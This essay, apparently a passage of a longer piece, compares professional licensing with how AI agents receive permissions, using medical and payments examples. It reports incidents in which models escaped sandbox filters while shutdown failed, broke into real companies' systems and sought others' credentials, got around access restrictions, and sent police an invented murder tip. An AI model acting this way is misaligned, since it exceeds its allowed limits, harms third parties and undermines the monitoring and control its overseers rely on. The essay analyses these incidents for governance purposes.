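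A regulator may also hesitate to use its main penalty, suspension. When a board suspends one doctor, her patients need to find another, but if it suspended an AI system that served most of a state's rural clinics, many people could lose their care on the same day. The Cicero bill would make a failing company hand over its patients' data within 72 hours, but somebody else would still have to treat them. A company that knew this might not take the threat of suspension very seriously. Regulators could keep the threat credible by making sure clinics had an alternative before they came to depend on one system.

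### The case for treating agents as products

In a September 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Joshua Sharfstein, formerly the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, rejects the comparison between AI agents and clinicians (described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*, 2026). He writes that a medical AI agent is still "a technology product sold for profit", and that it can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician. He wants independent checks on companies' claims about their agents and careful control of the conditions in which people use them.

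An agent that adjusts a patient's blood pressure medicine may be riskier when a company offers it to anyone online than when the same agent is recommended by a doctor who knows the patient and can notice if something goes wrong. Sharfstein also suggests that a counselling agent might help someone who uses it in moderation and harm someone who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day. He thinks clinicians and their professional organisations should help developers define which patients an agent serves and how it works with human clinicians.

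The California bill SB 903, which had reached the governor's desk by September 2026, would apply this kind of limit to mental health care. An AI system could score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a licensed professional, but could not decide what the score meant for the patient. The industry group TechNet objected that an earlier version would create "a clinician bottleneck" when there were already too few mental health workers. The bottleneck is deliberate, since the clinician is there to catch misleading scores, but it also means that some people will wait longer for help.

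Sharfstein is right that a company selling an agent has different motives from a person joining a profession. Product regulators also routinely test specific device models and order recalls of faulty ones, and that approach suits software better than a test of character does.

State law reserves acts such as prescribing to licensed people, and FDA approval of a device does not remove that restriction. Utah had to promise not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice before Doctronic's system could renew prescriptions. An agent that acts without a professional's authorisation will need some equivalent of a licence. If a clinician approves each action, product regulation and the clinician's own licence may be enough.

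Sharfstein's conditions of use also resemble a scope of practice, because they specify the patients, the agent's tasks and how clinicians oversee it. Bressman would keep the FDA's premarket assessment of systems. A regulator could therefore test the software as a product and then decide separately what it may do alone.

### Licensing a version, a function and a setting

The most promising repair is to license one version of a system for one function in one kind of setting, rather than a whole profession or company. The clinical grades that Liu and Liu propose are already this specific about function and setting. Bergman similarly argues that reviewing a model before release puts the check at the wrong level, because the clinical risk depends on where and how people use it.

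Suppose a regulator licenses version 3 of an agent to adjust the doses of two blood pressure drugs, within written limits, for up to 2,000 adults at clinics with a doctor on call. The table shows how the regulator might treat later changes.

| Change | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A clinic runs five more copies of version 3 | No new test, as long as the total stays within 2,000 patients |
| The company rewords an appointment reminder | Notice to the regulator and a quick automatic test |
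| The company switches to a new underlying model | Full tests, then supervised use before the new version acts alone |
| The company adds a diabetes drug | New evidence for that function |
| A maternity clinic wants to use the agent | A local trial, because pregnancy changes which drugs are safe |

This approach handles updates and uneven competence fairly well, and the patient limit reduces the damage from a shared flaw. It does less about systems recognising when they are being tested, so random checks of real work are still needed. It leaves deterrence to the rules on liability and insurance.

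The main drawback is the number of decisions. An agent with ten functions, used at 20 hospitals and updated every month, would need 2,400 approvals a year if a regulator considered every combination separately. The four gates could be used to divide the work. A national body could test each function of each version once, and each hospital could decide whether the agent suited its own patients, much as a medical director credentials a paramedic who already has a state licence. This agent would then need 120 national tests a year, many of them for small changes, and the hospitals would mostly check local results.

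An agent is also easier to test repeatedly than a paramedic. A new version can process 10,000 past cases overnight without acting on any of them. If its decisions differed from the old version's in 200 cases, reviewers could concentrate on those. They would also need to check some of the cases in which the decisions matched, because both versions could have made the same mistake.

Licensing a specific version of an AI system works only if the company knows which model it is using and can keep using it. Many medical AI companies rent a model from a larger developer. If that developer changed the model without notice, the service would continue on a version that had not been licensed. A licence could require the company to have a contract in which the developer agrees to keep the tested version available and to give warning before retiring it. Without such a contract, a clinic might have to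 use an untested agent or go without one.

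## A developer widening permissions compared with a licensing body

A developer that wants its agent to do more can usually just change a setting. This section compares how a company and a licensing body would handle one such change.

A hypothetical agent pays a small business's suppliers. It reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares the payment, which the owner approves with a click. The developer wants to let the agent pay invoices of up to $500 without the owner's approval.

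### As a product decision

Suppose the developer has 10,000 customers, whose agents prepare a million of these payments a month, and each approval takes 30 seconds. Removing the approvals would save customers about 8,300 hours a month, worth $250,000 at $30 an hour. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong and the average mistake costs $300, errors would cost $30,000 a month. Owners who approve every request without reading it already miss many of these errors, so the change would add less than $30,000 to their losses. On average, customers would save much more than they lose.

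The developer also has strong evidence. By the calculation used for Utah's trial, 30,000 payments without an error would put the error rate below about one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. These customers generate that many payments in a day. The developer could run a new version on last month's invoices without sending any money and compare the results with what the owners paid. But the owners' approvals don't reliably show which payments were correct, so the developer would also need to wait for suppliers' complaints and refund requests.

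Averages don't show the worst case. A fraudster who finds an invoice that fools one copy of the agent can send it to every customer, and one false $500 invoice each would cost 10,000 customers $5 million in total. The $500 limit doesn't prevent this. Delaying payments to new suppliers probably would, but it would also annoy customers, and the developer decides whether the extra safety is worth that.

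A developer can launch wider permissions for an agent without any outsider's agreement. A sensible company would try the change on a few hundred customers, describe it in the release notes and let owners turn it off. The developer gets a more attractive product and the owners save time, but the supplier whose money went to somebody else gains nothing and had no say in the change.

### As a change to a scope of practice

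Paying a business's bills doesn't require a licence, so the owner can ask an unlicensed assistant to do it. In a hypothetical state that reserved this work for licence holders, a licensing body might allow agents to prepare payments only if a person approved each one.

The developer would have to ask the licensing body for a wider scope, showing a need for it and a way to keep people safe, as an American medical director does when asking for ambulance workers to be allowed to give a new drug. If the evidence was unclear, the old rule would stay. The licensing body could also ask for evidence the developer had little commercial reason to collect, such as data on losses to suppliers or on results for owners who rarely check their accounts.

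The licensing body would then publish a draft and invite comments. Banks might ask for a daily limit. Bookkeepers would probably object, partly because they would lose work, but they also know how invoice fraud happens. The body could overrule them, though it would normally have to give reasons, as the Drug Enforcement Administration did when a member of the public objected to its rule on ambulance drugs.

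All this takes time. Ontario's Law Society took years to open family law to paralegals, though it changed their criminal work quickly in 2019. Delaying the payments change by a year would mean 100,000 more hours of clicking for customers. After subtracting the cost of errors, the lost benefit is about $2.6 million, so the delay is worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of preventing one $5 million fraud. For a more dangerous permission, a much smaller chance would justify the same delay.

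The two routes also differ after the decision.

| | Developer's new setting | Licensing body's new scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Lifts a restriction the company had imposed | Makes a forbidden act lawful |
| Public record | Release notes, while the logs stay private | The rule, a register of licence holders and often a list of penalties |
| Complaints | Customer support, which may not help a supplier who isn't a customer | Anyone affected can ask the body to investigate |
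| Withdrawal | The company can act at once, for any reason | The body can suspend a licence, but the holder can usually contest it |
| Liability | The customer contract may cap damages | The body can make insurance a condition of the licence |

### Three of the four gates

A developer that trains its agent, runs most of the tests and writes the permissions does much of what a paramedic's school, examiner and medical director do. For most agents, nobody does what the state does for paramedics, because the law doesn't require a licence.

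The comparison fits best when a developer's own staff use a model for their work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each move. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes the safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Before staff use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Once staff are using it, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

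Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model. But everyone involved works for OpenAI or helps govern it, and outsiders have no vote.

Holding all three roles gives a developer an advantage, because it can fix gaps in its tests itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff were trying out a model trained for long tasks in July 2026 when it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended staff access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. An ambulance service that found a gap in the paramedic examination would have to persuade a separate examiner to fill it.

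In the payments example, the business owner shares the role of credentialing employer with the developer, because she can refuse to let the agent pay alone. But she chooses among the options the developer offers, and if the developer changes the default, she may never make the choice at all.

Developers also use outside examiners. An outside partner built the cybersecurity exercises in which four Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, after a configuration mistake left the exercises connected to the internet. But Anthropic commissioned the exercises, ran them and interpreted the results, so using an outside partner did not make them an independent examination.

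Licensing bodies also combine roles, as Ontario's Law Society does for paralegals, so combining them is not enough to condemn the developer. It is more unusual that the developer sells the work of the agent it examines and can charge more if the agent passes, whereas a medical director who credentials a paramedic to give morphine does not normally collect a fee for each dose.

### How quickly a developer can stop an agent

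A developer can withdraw a permission from every copy of an agent at once, while a licensing body would need 1,000 cases to suspend 1,000 bookkeepers. OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 shows how well withdrawing a permission this way works.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. The payments agents would have sent almost 3,500 payments in that time.

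OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, enough time for about 14 payments. The 35 seconds don't include any delay before someone gives the order, and the control covers OpenAI's own research, not agents working for customers. Stopping an agent also doesn't recover money it has already sent.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work was safe. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it, so OpenAI learned within minutes that part of its argument had failed. A licensing body that had approved the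 same argument might not have found out until the company's next report.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, and it estimated that its new controls would add 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). These are substantial burdens for a company competing with others, so a developer may not always put sales first.

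OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing, but in August the company was rewriting that document, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Unlike a paramedic, who cannot revise the conditions of her own licence, OpenAI could rewrite its own commitments. No public body had the job of deciding whether either company's answer was good enough, though either may have been right about its own models, and the rewrite may improve the framework.

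### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one of the pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page gave no description. The police website marked the message as spam, and nobody investigated it.

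According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. An Ontario paralegal's scope instead lists what she may do, so work nobody thought of stays outside it. The payments developer could likewise let the agent pay only suppliers on an approved list. The agent would then have to ask about every new supplier, which would take some time but stop most false invoices.

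Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

When something goes wrong, British paramedics must inform the patient and apologise, under the standards of conduct set by their licensing body, the HCPC. This duty begins when the paramedic knows about the mistake, so a similar rule for Anthropic would have covered only the days after it discovered the tip. Paramedics usually know what they did to a patient, but a company running huge numbers of automated tests may not know what its agents did to a stranger. A duty to report would therefore do little unless the company also had to check what its agents had done.

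Developers can review records of work on a scale that no licensing body could match. After the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work. That search missed some relevant records and, as a result, one incident. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further incident as serious as the four it knew about.

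Anthropic's interpretation of the records was less reliable at first. In July it described three of the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had been reckless. One model had tried to use other people's credentials for payment processors and had looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. A developer thinking of letting an agent spend money would want to know about this behaviour and whether it came from a faulty test set-up or from the model.

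Anthropic publicly corrected its account, saying the first had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. Few professionals under investigation would volunteer as much. But for about six weeks, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's mistaken reading of evidence that only Anthropic held.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the police tip and other incidents, including cases where Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company said the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and it informed the White House and the agencies concerned about them. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught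 such behaviour. This resembles a suspended licence, except that Anthropic set the conditions for ending the suspension and will judge whether it has met them.

Disclosure may become less voluntary. The White House has ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A false tip or a payment to the wrong supplier might not count as one, since neither necessarily involves a security breach.

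### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has come closest to acting as an outside examiner. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises. The report covers catastrophic risks from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged the misalignment risk to be low.

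METR assessed that judgement in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

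The reason for the low risk matters for permissions. An examiner might pass a trainee because she is careful, or because she has not yet learned to do anything dangerous. In the second case, the pass doesn't justify giving her more dangerous work later, and the examiner would need to reassess her as her skills improved. AI models improve quickly, so METR's agreement with Anthropic in October is weak support for giving a stronger model wider permissions the following spring.

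The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redacted material was not important to its conclusions. A member of the public reading a redacted report cannot tell which situation applies.

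Outside reviewers can change a developer's report as well as criticise it. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted February version and a revised March version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

Outside assessors are gaining more access to AI developers. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the cybersecurity incidents for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that places assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

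None of these reviewers can refuse permission. They also concentrate on severe risks from the most capable models, so the payments developer could remove its approval step without any of them noticing. This focus is a reasonable use of a small number of experts, but it leaves companies to decide most everyday permissions.

### Who has to prove what

In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to give the government authority to block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026).

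On 16 October, Politico published a more specific proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

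The leaked test reverses the burden of proof used in licensing. A would-be paramedic has to show that she is competent, and if the examiners can't tell, she doesn't get a licence. Under the bill, if the government and the developer both had inconclusive evidence, the developer could release the model.

The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder still. Officials might have good evidence that a model would help criminals attack banks within a year or two, but still be unable to show that the danger was imminent. The $5 million invoice fraud would clearly fail the test because it isn't a catastrophe. The bill would therefore do nothing about most of the permissions that a scope of practice would cover.

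There is a case for putting the burden on the government. Officials can block a model for political reasons or because a competitor has lobbied them, and delay does harm even when nobody sees it. A court hearing makes the government produce its evidence. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* reports, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had also opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions against developers, while pressing for public disclosure of risks. A developer has an interest in weak blocking powers, but it could also sincerely think disclosure is safer than official discretion.

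A legislature could set different burdens of proof for different tasks, a kind of distinction that licensing laws already make. It could require a developer to prove that an agent is safe before the agent prescribes drugs, but require the government to prove that an agent is dangerous before stopping it from paying $500 invoices.

### When the licensing body is the problem

Developers have good reasons to fear licensing bodies. On North Carolina's dental licensing board, six of the eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and shops began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and many left the business.

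The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as unlawful restraint of competition. The board replied that it was a state agency and so exempt from federal competition law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the board. It held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

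The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who wrote *The Licensing Racket* (2025), found similar behaviour in Tennessee. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she describes a programmer who sold schools and hospitals software that recognised people not allowed on the premises. The state's board for alarm installers decided he needed an installer's licence. Getting one would have taken months, and in the meantime his competitors caught up. The board also pursued someone for putting up a neighbour's doorbell camera.

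Allensworth doesn't attribute all of this to greed. She argues that board members know their own trade very well but are not experts in regulation, and don't see how their rules slow the adoption of new technology. A board of bookkeepers asked about the payments agent might, in good faith, remember every invoice fraud they had caught and give little thought to the 8,300 hours.

A developer is usually biased toward wide permissions because it profits from them, whereas established practitioners profit from narrow ones. But a developer that dominates the market might support strict rules if they were expensive enough to keep out smaller rivals. Replacing the bookkeepers on the board with people from large AI companies would not remove the conflict of interest.

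The Supreme Court's conditions for active supervision do not apply to developers, but they are a useful comparison. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, have the power to veto or change the decision, and not take part in the market. METR examines the substance of a developer's safety claims and does not sell a rival model, but it has no veto. OpenAI's senior managers can reject a proposal, but they run a company that sells the model. Its board committee is further removed from the business but is still part of the organisation it oversees.

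### What evaluators, insurers and courts could supply

Outside evaluators could take over the examination. A bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent verification organisations to audit their safety policies twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says these auditors would report to the director of CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, which would also run the scheme. The auditors could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe was imminent.

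The developer would choose and pay its auditor, so a strict auditor might lose business to a lenient one. CAISI could limit this by assigning auditors itself or by having a second firm recheck a sample of audits. The audits would also examine a developer's policies for catastrophic risk, which would not tell a business owner whether the payments agent can recognise a false invoice. To find that out, an evaluator would have to test the agent on that specific permission, perhaps by sending it fake invoices at unannounced times.

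Insurers could put some of the pressure on a developer that a licence holder feels. In the payments example, ordinary errors would cost $360,000 a year, or $36 per customer. If the $5 million fraud had a 10% chance of happening in a given year, it would add an expected $50 per customer. A daily limit that reduced the possible fraud to $500,000 would cut that $50 to $5. An insurer that based its premium on these expected losses would give the developer a financial reason to add the limit, without a hearing or a vote.

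This works well for payments because the losses are in money and customers usually notice them. But the 10% is a guess, and an insurer with no history of claims might get it badly wrong or refuse cover. Insurers also care only about harm that somebody can claim for. The false tip could have wasted detectives' time and distressed a grieving family, but it might never have led to a claim. A developer that dislikes the price can also go without insurance unless the law or the customer requires it.

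Courts can compensate people and force a company to hand over its records, which METR cannot do. They also decide cases in public and do not need the developer's invitation. But they act mostly after the harm, and few people would sue over a $300 mistake. The contract may limit what those who do sue can recover, as Doctronic's terms tried to do. A supplier who never agreed to the contract may not be bound by those limits, but would first have to find out that an agent had sent the money elsewhere.

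These institutions could therefore test agents, price the risk of their mistakes and compensate some of the victims. None of them can make it unlawful for an agent to act before it has passed a test, keep an official register of what each version may do, or take complaints from anyone the agent has affected. That requires legal authority, which a public agency could exercise without a board of bookkeepers. The agency could require an independent test and insurance before an agent made payments alone, and leave the testing and pricing to others. It would still have to decide which permissions were dangerous enough to justify the delay.
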